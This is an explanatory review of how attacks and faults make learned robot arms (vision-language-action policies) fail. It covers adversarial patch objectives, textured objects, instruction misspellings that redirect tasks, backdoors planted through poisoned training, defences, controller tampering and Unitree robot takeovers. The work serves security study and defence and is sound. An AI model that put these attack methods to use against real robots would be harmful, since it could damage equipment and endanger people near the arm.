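# How small motion errors in manipulated robots become irreversible task failures

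## How learned robot controllers move, and what an irreversible failure is

Robot manipulation is the use of a mechanical arm and gripper to pick up, move, join or place objects. Traditional industrial arms repeat motions that an engineer programmed. In recent years researchers have built arms that instead run a policy, which is a learned controller that maps camera images, joint readings and an instruction to motion commands. A policy can adjust when a bowl is in a new place, which a fixed program cannot do. This flexibility is also a weakness, because anything that changes the image or the instruction may change the motion.

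A disturbance is anything, deliberate or accidental, that changes the robot's motion. An attack is a disturbance designed to make the robot fail or misbehave. The resulting motion error may start out tiny, and whether it grows depends on how the robot's controller turns images into movement.

### One task through the control loop

A robot arm is at a table with a bowl and a plate on it, and a person types "put the bowl on the plate". The learned controller, called the policy, receives a camera image, the sentence and, in many systems, the current joint angles. It returns a short list of numbers.

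Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on a large vision-language model and output robot actions. An early open example is OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. *OpenVLA* (2024) reassigns 256 little-used entries in the language model's vocabulary so that each has a numerical meaning. The model then produces a movement as it would produce words, using one entry per number.

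The usual action has seven numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write it as

A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

Of the seven numbers in an action, the first three specify how the gripper moves along three axes, the next three how it rotates, and the last whether it opens or closes. This format draws heavily on the Open X-Embodiment project, which pooled recordings from many kinds of robot. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), the project put all the recordings into the same form, with one camera image, an instruction and a seven-number action. The convention has exceptions, such as two-armed robots, which need more numbers.

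With 256 steps per number, each step is small. Wang and colleagues put one step at about 0.007 in their action units and note that an error of one step hardly affects the task. In most cases, therefore, a single slightly wrong number is harmless, and only a larger or persistent error causes trouble.

The policy outputs a target position, and a low-level controller, a simple and fast program, drives the motors to move the arm there. In the system that *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) describes, this program runs inside the motors, and the gap between commanded and actual position determines how hard the arm pushes. When the arm moves freely, the gap closes quickly. But if the policy commands a point one centimetre below the table top, the gap cannot close, and the position error becomes a force on the table.

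The gripper has now moved, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

### Relative and absolute commands

The Δ in the formula marks a relative command, which gives a movement from a reference position, such as two centimetres to the left. An absolute command gives a position in the robot's own coordinates or a set of joint angles. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that uses both kinds of command. It outputs relative gripper movements in simulation and absolute joint angles on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms.

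Suppose someone nudges the arm five millimetres aside. An absolute command for the next position pulls it back, but a relative command that starts from the displaced position keeps that error until the policy corrects it from a new image. According to *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), absolute commands are harder to learn because the policy has to work out from images where things are in the robot's coordinates; relative commands are easier, but noise, delay and imperfect tracking can add up until the arm drifts.

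Policies that predict several movements at once must also define them either step-wise or chunk-wise. Each step-wise movement starts from where the previous one should have ended, while every chunk-wise movement is measured from the arm's position at the start of the sequence. If each of eight step-wise movements is one millimetre too long, the last target is off by eight millimetres. The same error in eight chunk-wise movements puts every target off by one millimetre. Feng and colleagues prove the general case. If the prediction errors over k movements have a combined size (Euclidean norm) of at most δ, the position errors, measured the same way, can reach about (2k+1)δ/π in the step-wise version but never exceed δ in the chunk-wise or absolute version. The step-wise factor is about 5.4 for eight movements and about 16 for twenty-five.

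Their experimental results are consistent with the proof. On three tasks with a real arm, chunk-wise commands beat step-wise ones by more than 10% on average. Across more than 13,000 real runs, relative commands also beat absolute ones, with average progress scores of 89.6 and 69.0 respectively in one single-arm comparison. The 2023 study of low-cost hardware had found that relative joint positions performed worse. Feng and colleagues say relative commands win when the implementation follows modern practice, which includes measuring from the start of the chunk, and this condition may explain the disagreement.

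### Open-loop and closed-loop execution

These movements form an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts from one observation and executes before taking another. The 2023 study brought the idea into robot imitation learning. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions, or 56 numbers, in a single pass (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026). In simulation, Kim and colleagues ran all eight before giving the policy a new image. Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the same model at 20 commands per second in *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), so each chunk lasted 0.4 seconds. On ALOHA, a chunk had 25 actions at 25 per second, so it lasted one second.

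Within that second the robot runs open-loop with respect to the camera, so if the bowl slips, it still carries out the remaining actions. The low-level controller keeps correcting the joints, but towards targets that the policy chose before the slip. Closed-loop visual control resumes with the next image.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) distinguishes the number of actions in each chunk a policy predicts from the number the robot executes before it replans. Executing many makes the robot slow to respond to new information, while executing few makes it jerky, because successive predictions may follow different plans, such as passing above an obstacle and then below it. Computing time is also a problem. The VLA model π0 is meant to issue a command every 20 milliseconds but needs 46 milliseconds for the first stage of its calculation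 alone, and a version of OpenVLA tuned for speed needed 321. If the arm waits for each new chunk, it pauses between chunks, and its motion then differs from the motion in the policy's training data. The paper's method computes the next chunk while the current one runs, and holds fixed the actions that the arm will have executed by the time the new chunk is ready.

Other designs vary how long the robot goes without an update. *PACE* (2026) places the replanning points where the predicted motion slows down. *πR²* (2026) feeds fresh joint readings into the policy within a chunk, while the slower image processing runs in the background. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *LIBERO-Recover* (2026), policies with shorter chunks recovered from mistakes more often.

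A new image helps only if the policy responds to it. Kim and colleagues watched the model RDT-1B miss a bowl and keep pouring ingredients into the empty space beside it. They suspect it relied too heavily on its joint readings. In the same experiments, another model, π0, missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again.

### Learning by imitation, and the LIBERO benchmark

Most of these policies learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records each image and the action that went with it. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to what the person did. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimise as

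L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

where aₜ is the demonstrated action at time t, o≤ₜ the observations up to then, l the instruction and θ the policy's adjustable parameters. The technical name is behavioural cloning. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 demonstrations. The method has a known gap, which the 2023 study names as its main challenge: an early error can take the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where further errors become more likely.

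Much of the evidence on disturbances comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Most later papers use four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the robot must pick between two identical bowls by their position and put the correct one on a plate. The Object suite changes the item to move, the Goal suite keeps the scene but changes the goal, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

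The simulator ends a run and counts it as a success when every logical statement in the goal, such as On(A, B) or Open(X), is true. Nothing else affects the result, so a run in which the arm knocks over a bottle and then sets the bowl on the plate still succeeds if the goal does not mention the bottle.

### How papers count success

A success rate is the share of runs in which the goal is met within the time limit. Kim and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite, 50 for each task, and measured an average success rate of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, against 76.5% for the original OpenVLA. The best policies have since come close to 100%. The time limit is counted in control steps. LIBERO-Recover, for instance, allows 520 steps, or 26 seconds at 20 commands per second.

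An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated aim, and papers define that aim differently. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on three VLA models, uses three definitions: the task fails, the arm stays still throughout, or the arm carries out a full sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. Its tests on a real arm show how much these definitions differ in practice. The task was to put a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish bin. One attack made the arm crash into the bin, another made it drop the chicken halfway, and a third made it put the chicken neatly on a plate.

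*AttackVLA* points out that the first definition also counts runs the policy would have failed anyway. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) shows the size of this problem for backdoors, which are behaviours planted through poisoned training that appear only when a trigger is present. Four models with no backdoor, tested with the trigger object in the scene, failed between 5.8% and 32.3% of runs on average. On the Long suite, OpenVLA failed 56% of runs without a backdoor. One backdoor scored 96.2% on the same model and suite, so it added about 40 percentage points.

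A failed task also does not mean that the attacker controls the robot. With the same backdoor method on OpenVLA-OFT and the Goal suite, the robot failed the original task in 94.2% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. An abstract could report either number as the attack success rate.

Wang and colleagues also measure the motion itself. For each number in the action, they divide the difference between the commanded and correct values by the largest possible difference. This measure reveals large deviations that a pass-or-fail result would not, but it doesn't show whether the arm touched anything.

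### Three grades of "irreversible"

Papers on robot failure use "irreversible" for quite different outcomes, most of which fall into three grades. In the table, a "cell" is the area a robot works in, including the machines and tools inside it.

| Grade | What it means | Everyday example | Factory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy cannot finish in the time left | The gripper keeps closing beside a mug until the time limit | An arm is still realigning a gear when the station's cycle time runs out |
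| 2 | No robot in that cell could finish without help | The mug rolls under the sofa | A screw falls behind the guard fence, and a technician has to fetch it |
| 3 | An object, a machine or a person suffers permanent harm | The mug shatters | The arm cracks a circuit board |

A better policy or more time can turn a grade 1 failure into a success. Whether a grade 2 failure can be reversed depends on the hardware, so a longer arm or a second robot may help. The term "irreversible damage" applies only to grade 3 failures, which a robot cannot undo by any later action.

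Wu and colleagues offer a precise test for grade 1. For a policy π, a state s and a number of remaining steps H, they define

Q_π(s, H) = Pr(task succeeds within H steps, starting from s, with the disturbance gone)

A recoverable state is one from which a given policy can still complete the task in the time left. When the policy and simulator contain no randomness, Q is either 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues disturbed the policy with an adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern in the camera's view, optimised to corrupt the policy's output. Many runs never recovered after the patch was gone. They found that no object had left the workspace in those runs and that every run ended because it ran out of steps. They conclude that the scenes had mostly not changed irreversibly, which makes these grade 1 failures. The check is coarse, since an object can stay on the table but lie where no gripper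 can grasp it.

LIBERO-Recover instead counts a failure as recoverable if any policy could complete the task from there. This criterion separates grade 1 from grade 2. People steered the robot to recovery in 413 of the failure scenes, which showed that those scenes were recoverable, but they were used for training. A vision-language model classified the final test scenes from video by the kind of recovery each needed, so a few may be grade 2.

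Some papers use "irreversible" more loosely. Li and colleagues warn of "potentially irreversible outcomes" and list a misapplied surgical tool, a car that ignores a pedestrian and an industrial robot that disregards a safety zone. The first two can easily be grade 3. But a robot that enters a safety zone while nobody is there has broken a rule and can still back out. So when a paper calls a failure irreversible, the reader has to check which grade its evidence supports.

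That last example is a safety violation, meaning that the robot did something it must never do, such as striking a person or pressing too hard. This is separate from task failure, which means that the robot did not achieve its goal. Either can occur without the other. An arm that freezes above the table may harm nothing, but it has failed its task, and *AttackVLA* counts this as a successful attack. LIBERO's rules would count an arm as successful if it put the bowl on the plate after crushing somebody's finger.

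## How altered images, objects and instructions change a robot's motion

A policy acts on camera images, an instruction and often joint readings, so a person can disturb a robot by changing those inputs without altering the arm or its software. Most published attacks change the image. Some researchers use a digital attack, which inserts an adversarial patch directly into the image data. Others print the pattern, or put it on an object, and let the camera photograph it. Fewer attacks change a few letters or words of the instruction.

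An attacker with white-box access has the policy's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one with black-box access can only run the policy and watch the result. Anyone can download OpenVLA or π0, so white-box access to them is easy to get, but it is harder to get for a model that a company has trained further and kept private.

### What an attacker optimises when the output is motion

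An attack on a robot needs an objective that describes a harmful movement, because changing the model's output may not be enough. An error of one step on OpenVLA's 256-step scale hardly affects the task, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes. In one of the earliest studies of such attacks on VLA models, Wang and colleagues defined three objectives. For each, a computer adjusts the colours of a patch to minimise a quantity L, averaged (E) over many recorded images.

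The action discrepancy objective pushes the numbers in the action as far as possible from their correct values:

L = E[ Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − fᵢ)² ]

Here ŷᵢ is the policy's prediction for number i with the patch in view, and fᵢ is the end of the allowed range farther from the correct value. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, fᵢ is −1, and L is smallest when the arm makes the largest possible movement in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because large, forceful movements are more likely to be dangerous.

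The position objective concerns only the three numbers that move the gripper through space, and aims at a wrong direction:

L = E[ α cos(p̂, p) + β / ‖p̂ − p‖ ]

In this formula, p is the correct movement, p̂ is the movement the policy predicts with the patch in view, and α and β weight the two terms. The cosine is 1 when the movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The fraction shrinks as the movements get further apart. In the runs Wang and colleagues plotted, this attack made the arm wander, sometimes out of the camera's view.

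The target objective asks for a particular action:

L = −E[ Σᵢ log P(tᵢ) ]

P(tᵢ) is the probability that the patched policy assigns to tᵢ, the attacker's target value. In the experiments the target was zero, so a successful attack on the first number would stop the arm from moving along the axis that number controls.

Wang and colleagues tested the patches with white-box access to four versions of OpenVLA, one for each LIBERO suite. The models failed 23.5% of runs on average without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Patches made with the action discrepancy objective raised the failure rate to 100% when the objective covered all three position numbers, and patches made with the position objective raised it to 89.7%. With the target objective, the rate ranged from 67.6% to 100%, depending on which numbers the objective held at zero. It was lowest for rotation about the x-axis,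 which many tasks hardly need.

The same experiments tested a method from image classification, which only makes the correct answer less likely and ignores the geometry of movement. It caused at least 99.5% of runs to fail, so an attacker with full access to a simulated robot did not need a motion objective to ruin the task. The motion objective did produce larger errors. With the action discrepancy patch, the first number was off by 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the classification method.

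The action discrepancy objective also worked better than the classification method on a model that the attacker had not used. Wang and colleagues made patches with the original OpenVLA and images of real robots, then tested them on the LIBERO versions of the model. On the Object suite, the classification method caused 60.8% of runs to fail and the action discrepancy objective 98.8%. The test used a simulated arm and a digital patch, although the paper calls this the "physical" setting.

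### A gripper that closes on nothing

OpenVLA chooses each number in the action from a list. π0 and π0.5 instead use flow matching, turning random numbers into an action chunk through a series of ten small corrections. In an earlier benchmark, π0 was much harder to disturb than OpenVLA. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) argues that π0 seemed robust because the attacks used ignored these corrections.

The attack used white-box access to the model and pasted a patch over 2% of the wrist camera's image. A patch made with a version of the action discrepancy objective broke 13.2% of the LIBERO tasks that π0 could otherwise do. A patch of the same size that corrupted the first of the ten corrections broke 99.8%, while a patch of random colours broke 3.7%. The newer π0.5 needed a patch with four times the area, which broke 99.3%. These percentages leave out the share of runs that fail without any patch.

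The first correction matters because each later one starts from its result. Tae and Lee showed the policy the patch during a single early correction and clean images during the rest. The resulting error shrank at first, then grew about threefold. An error can therefore grow within one prediction, before the arm moves.

The effect also had a threshold. When Tae and Lee let the patch's colours differ from plain grey by at most 5% of the full range, no more than 8.2% of tasks failed. When they raised the limit to 10%, 97% failed, so a test with a slightly weaker patch could make the same policy look safe.

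The patched robots failed consistently. In the five runs that Tae and Lee traced, the gripper closed after 3.8 control steps on average, whereas it normally closed after about 46, when it had reached the bowl. The arm then kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. A closed gripper can open again, so by itself this is a grade 1 failure, one that the policy does not recover from in the time left. A success rate does not show whether the arm hit anything on the way.

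Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker two or three centimetres wide, but they tested it only digitally and only in LIBERO. They also found that its effect depends heavily on the model. A patch made for π0 broke 8.9% of tasks on π0.5, even at the larger size, and one made for π0.5 broke 24.7% on π0. An attacker would therefore need the parameters of the model the robot runs, or of a very similar one.

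### Attackers who see less, and patterns on objects

The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues made its patches from recordings of whole runs, but someone standing near a robot might see only the beginning of a task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by a different group (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), studies this case. The attacker sees the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and then has to leave one fixed patch in view for the rest. The attacker has "grey-box" access, which means they can query the model and read the internal signals needed to make the patch, but cannot alter the model or command the arm.

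The attack success rate averaged 81.0% over the four LIBERO suites with 30 frames and 58.7% with 10. The older action discrepancy objective, limited to the same 30 frames, averaged about 59%. On the Long suite, the direction of movement changed as soon as the patch appeared, mostly by 30 to 60 degrees. The attack was weakest on the Spatial suite with 10 frames, where it succeeded 33.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that that suite's short, tightly constrained motions give the robot a chance to correct small deviations.

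The exact size of the simulated effect is uncertain because it is unclear how the paper calculated these rates. It defines attack success as the share of runs that fail under attack, which would include runs that fail anyway. But it reports a rate of 12.0% for the action discrepancy objective on the Long suite with 10 frames, and OpenVLA normally fails about 46% of runs on that suite. Taken literally, these figures would mean the patch made the robot far more reliable. The researchers may have counted only runs that succeed without a patch.

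Another weakness of a flat patch is that it looks different when the camera or the object turns. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the pattern on the surface of the object that the robot has to handle. They tested this white-box attack on four models in LIBERO. The failure rate rose from 24.1% to 88.1% for OpenVLA, from 4.7% to 76.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 4.6% to 71.8% for π0 and from 2.8% to 69.3% for π0.5.

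In Chen and colleagues' controls, random noise on the same objects raised the failure rate only to 31.1% for OpenVLA and 7.4% for π0.5. Painting the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue had a similarly small effect on the two OpenVLA models. Most of the increase in failures therefore came from the particular pattern rather than an unfamiliar colour. When the object turned, the failure rate fell from 100% to 63.4% for a flat patch but stayed above 80% for the textured objects.

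The textures also carried over between models better than the *DRIFT* patch did. Textures made for π0 caused π0.5 to fail in 49.2% to 58.4% of runs, depending on the suite. The effect was weaker between unrelated designs. Textures made for OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in 27.8% to 36.5% of runs. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore a weaker defence, at least when a closely related model is public.

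In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm using only the outputs of two models, π0 and RDT, without access to their parameters. The design objective combined task failure, distance from the robot's normal path and sudden changes of direction. They tested the ball on 13 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, placing it at random in the workspace.

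In tidy scenes, the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 36.4% for π0 and from 57.1% to 25.7% for RDT. Clutter and changing light alone reduced both models' success to about a third, and adding the ball reduced it to about 2%. The ball lowered success by slightly fewer percentage points in these scenes than in the tidy ones, although Yang and colleagues take the 2% result as a sign that complex scenes amplify the attack. When only one of the robot's three cameras could see the ball, success still fell by 14 to 19 percentage points.

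### Printed patterns and real arms

A digital patch reaches the policy exactly as the attacker designed it, but a printed patch has to work despite changes caused by the printer's colours, the room's lighting, the camera's angle and anything that passes in front of it. Four of the studies include tests on real robot arms.

| Study | What the camera saw | Arm | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | An adversarial patch | UR10e | Attack success above 43% in 100 trials over three tasks |
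| Wang and colleagues (2026) | A printed patch, 18 cm by 18 cm | ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another |
| Yang and colleagues | A patterned ball, 6 cm across | ALOHA | Average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT |
| Chen and colleagues | 3D-printed objects with patterned surfaces | Franka Emika Panda | About 67% of runs failed, against 41% to 51% with flat patches |

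The results show that attacks on real robots are possible, but the comparisons behind them vary in quality. The 2024 study reports no failure rate for its real tasks without the patch, so we can't tell how many of those failures the patch caused. The 2026 patch study has a proper baseline, with 50 runs per task in each condition, but its patch was large and stood on a rigid support roughly facing the camera. The study didn't test an ordinary picture of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drop in success came from the patch's pattern and how much from putting a large new object in the scene.

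Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball, so the ball experiment also lacks this control. The simulated controls suggest that random patterns do much less harm than optimised ones, but those controls used other models and mostly smaller patterns. The ball's effect did carry over from simulation to the real robot. On the five tasks that Yang and colleagues repeated with the real robot, the drop in success was 81% to 82% as large as in the simulator. The patch in the 2024 study lost more than half its effect, falling from 100% in simulation to 43% on the real robot, although the tasks also differed.

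All four studies measure whether the task succeeded. The 2024 paper describes erratic movements that could endanger people nearby, but reports no measurements of force, speed or contact. These tests are therefore good evidence of task failure on real hardware, but they do not establish how often such an attack would cause irreversible damage.

### Edited instructions

The policy reads the instruction again every time it predicts a new chunk, so a wrong word can affect the whole run. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack policies by making small edits to their instructions. The attacker has black-box access and learns only from what the robot does. They trained it on π0.5, then tested it on unseen LIBERO tasks with π0.5 and five other models.

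Edits to the instruction, averaging 13 characters, lowered the success rate from 93.9% to 73.3%. Success fell from 100% to 51.1% on the Goal suite, but by only about nine percentage points on the Spatial and Object suites. This is likely because the scene in the Goal suite stays the same from task to task, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other two suites, a policy may be able to infer much of the task from the image.

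Wu and colleagues also trained attackers with other aims. One made runs 55% longer on average, from 184 to 282 steps, with edits of about 122 characters. Another raised the number of constraint violations by 33%, with edits of about 64 characters. The second result matters more for safety because the count includes collisions, excessive force and joints pushed past their limits. But the normal count was already 618 per run, or more than three per control step. It must include a lot of routine contact, so a 33% rise does not mean 33% more accidents. For π0 on the Spatial suite, the count fell from 551 to 326.

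The test was small, with 60 runs per model, and a single run changes the result on one suite by 6.7 percentage points. The baseline was another language model acting as the attacker rather than harmless rewording of the same length, so some of the effect may be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. The test did not include a real robot.

### Making a robot fail and making it obey

A robot can fail a task in many ways, but only a few movements will carry out a particular plan. This suggests that causing failure should be easier than taking control. Early studies could not settle this because they measured both by task failure. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues judged its target objective by how often the original task failed. Chen and colleagues also made textures meant to draw the gripper towards a different place, and reported failure rates of 71% to 91%. The commanded actions stayed close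 to the target actions on average, but that average does not show how often the gripper reached the place the attacker intended.

In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked eight world action models, which are policies that predict a short video of what will happen next along with the actions. The attack was white-box and ran only in simulation. It added one fixed, faint pattern to every frame from every camera, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, to push one chosen number in the action towards its largest value in the dataset. To measure failure and control separately, they recorded the success rate and how far that number moved towards the target, as a percentage of half its range.

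On LIBERO, the attack reduced three models' success rates from between 94% and 100% to zero and shifted the motion measure by 56% to 91%. It reduced a fourth model, LingBot-VA, to a success rate of between 2% and 11% but shifted the measure by only 18% to 20%, so it made nearly every run fail while gaining little control over the motion. On RoboTwin, the success rate under attack was at most 2% for every model tested, but the shift ranged from about 29% to 85%.

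Random noise of the same strength lowered the success of the model FastWAM on the Long suite from 94% to 52%, but moved the chosen number by less than 1% of half its range. Dai and colleagues conclude that task failure and targeted control are distinct. Even their strongest result gives the attacker only limited control, since the attack pushes one number in one direction and leaves the others free. This can keep the arm drifting to one side, but it doesn't make the robot carry out a task the attacker chose.

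One exception to this pattern is *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), in which changing a few characters in the instruction made robots complete a different task. In the main example, the instruction is to put a bowl on the stove, the attacker misspells "stove", and the robot puts the bowl on a plate. An attack counts as successful only if the original goal is not met and the object ends up where the attacker wanted it. Across nine models in LIBERO, between 82.8% and 97.5% of attacks succeeded, with edits averaging about three characters.

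Puthumanaillam and colleagues calculated these percentages only from cases in which the robot could do the original task when asked normally and the attacker's task when asked directly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task when asked directly in 69.4% of cases, so its rate of 91.8% corresponds to at most 64% of all cases. For π0.5, the same calculation gives at most 89%. Even after this adjustment, the robots did what the attacker wanted far more often than one would expect from the image attacks.

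The selection also suggests why. The policy has already learned to put the bowl on the plate, so the misspelling only has to switch it from one learned behaviour to another, whereas the image attack in *SteerTrace* has to force a movement that may not belong to any task. An experiment on π0.5's internal signals supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the signals for the misspelled destination with the normal ones, the first movements stopped resembling the attacker's task. Doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference.

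The attacker here controls only the text, but can try many candidate instructions on the same policy, in the same scene and from the same starting state, and keep one that works. The attacker in *SABER* cannot run such trials on each new case, which may be why that attack has a much smaller effect. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested several models on a real SO-100 arm, where success at the original task fell sharply under the edited instructions.

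Making a robot fail is usually easier than making it perform a movement the attacker has chosen. The difference is greatest when that movement is arbitrary and smaller when it belongs to a task the robot has already learned. A bowl on the wrong surface is easy to put back, but the risk of lasting harm would depend on which other tasks the policy has learned and what is within the arm's reach.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

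The simplest defence against an altered image is to degrade it slightly before the policy sees it. JPEG compression removes fine detail that some adversarial patterns depend on. In the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, it barely weakened the patch made from the start of a run. The average attack success rate fell from 81.0% to 79.2% with compression and to 80.2% with blurring. Chen and colleagues tried compression, blur, added noise and a smaller range of colours against their textured objects, and the failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%.

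Compression worked much better against the small patch on the wrist image. At a JPEG quality setting of 50, Tae and Lee found that the attack success rate fell to 2%. When they gave the attacker knowledge of the defence, by including compression in the process that makes the patch, the rate rose to 28.7%, still far below the original 99.8%. The protection was weaker on the Long suite, where even the heaviest compression left the attack success rate between 16% and 21%. Compression also removes detail that the robot may need. Without a patch, the robot's success rate ranged from 71% to 100% across the settings tested.

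These results probably differ because the patterns were made differently. Chen and colleagues built their textures from smooth patches of colour and trained them to withstand blur and changes of brightness so that they would survive printing. A pattern made for the physical world has in effect already been exposed to something like compression. If this explanation is right, compression will be least useful against the attacks that are easiest to carry out on a real robot.

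The equivalent defence for edited instructions is to clean up the text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on the Goal suite, where 95.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Removing punctuation lowered the rate to 58.3%, and a spelling checker lowered it to 31.8% while keeping 96.9% of the robot's normal success. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks lowered it furthest, to 7.4%, and kept 94.2% of normal success. However, a robot that accepts only listed tasks loses much of the flexibility that makes a language interface attractive. An attacker who could test edits against the spelling checker might also find some that it does not repair.

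Another idea is to check the joint positions that appear in the camera image. In 2024, Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, and suspected that the policy was mistaking the patch for part of the robot. They suggest estimating each joint's position from the image and rejecting positions that the arm's structure does not allow. The estimates could also be compared with readings from the joint sensors, which a patch does not affect.

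Giving the policy correct joint readings is not enough, however. π0 had them throughout the *DRIFT* tests and still failed almost every run. The check would have to be a separate program that can overrule the policy or stop the arm. It would still miss a pattern that only misleads the policy about an object such as the bowl, because joint readings only give the arm's position. And an attacker who knew about the check could try to make a patch that doesn't change the arm's apparent position.

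All of these defences have been tested only against particular attacks, so a better attack may defeat them. A certified defence would prove mathematically that no patch up to a stated size can change the action by more than a stated amount. Its value would depend on both limits. A guarantee for a patch that covers 2% of an image would not apply to an 18 cm sheet that fills much more of the view. A guarantee for each action would also not cover the whole task, because with relative commands the permitted errors could add up and leave the robot well away from the bowl.

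## How tampered control software and faulty joints change a robot's motion

A robot can make the wrong movement even when its policy chooses the correct action, because every command passes through the low-level controller and then the joints. A jammed joint or tampering with the controller's settings changes the movement without altering the camera image or the instruction, so cleaning up the policy's inputs doesn't protect against either.

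### Tampering with an industrial controller

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on a real factory arm, an ABB IRB140 with six joints and a 6 kg payload. An intruder who could reach the controller over a network, but had no valid password, could exploit software flaws to gain complete control, including over the feedback loop's settings, the calibration values, the task program and the status display. The arm ran fixed programs rather than a learned policy, but a policy's commands also depend on a controller of this kind.

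The feedback loop keeps each joint on its path. It measures the gap e between the joint's target angle and its actual angle, and calculates the drive signal u as

u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt

The three gains K set how strongly the motor reacts to the current gap, the accumulated gap and the gap's rate of change. Quarta and colleagues halved K_p for the first joint and programmed a straight horizontal movement. This single change made the gripper stray from its normal path by less than 2 mm, which hardly matters when a robot puts a bowl on a plate but can ruin a machined part. Larger changes can make the loop unstable, so that a joint overshoots its target, but the researchers did not have permission to test those.

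Calibration values link each sensor reading to a joint angle. If the value for the base joint is wrong by one degree, a gripper 50 cm from that joint's axis is nearly 9 mm from where the controller calculates it to be. A policy might correct part of this error from the camera image, but its joint readings would still be wrong. Comparing the joint readings with the image would reveal a mismatch, but not which was wrong.

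Quarta and colleagues also prepared false calibration values meant to drive the joints past their mechanical limits. They never started the robot with these values, but they showed the altered files to a technician who normally operated the arm, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive. The evidence for irreversible damage is therefore an expert's judgement, unlike the 2 mm deviation, which was measured.

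Another test changed the display on the handheld control unit to show that the motors were off and the robot was in manual mode, when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the display could step within reach of an arm that was ready to move. This would endanger people even if every movement were accurate. ABB has since patched or mitigated all the flaws.

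### Takeovers of Unitree robots

More recent findings concern Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four of its models. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an intruder root access, or full control of the robot's operating system, and one compromised robot could attack others in range. That December, at a Chaos Computer Club event, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented another flaw, in Unitree's cloud service, that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

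In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 robot dog, which he and a colleague found on a robot they had bought themselves. An intruder could exploit one without logging in and the other by altering data in the robot's phone app. Both gave root access, which persisted because the intruder's code ran whenever someone pressed certain buttons on the remote control. In the same month, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, warned that someone could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them. The problem appeared to affect every model on sale, although nobody had published a way to get an altered update onto a robot.

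In August, Laflamme disclosed two ways to break into the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes a Bluetooth attack by someone near the robot, who needs neither pairing nor a password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack by someone on the same network as the robot, who also needs no login. Both attacks worked on firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Bluetooth attack reached the computer that controls the robot's locomotion, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

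Unitree had fixed a related fault in its cloud service in July, but at the time of disclosure owners had no confirmed firmware fix to install. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported on 4 December that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, was said to block the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it.

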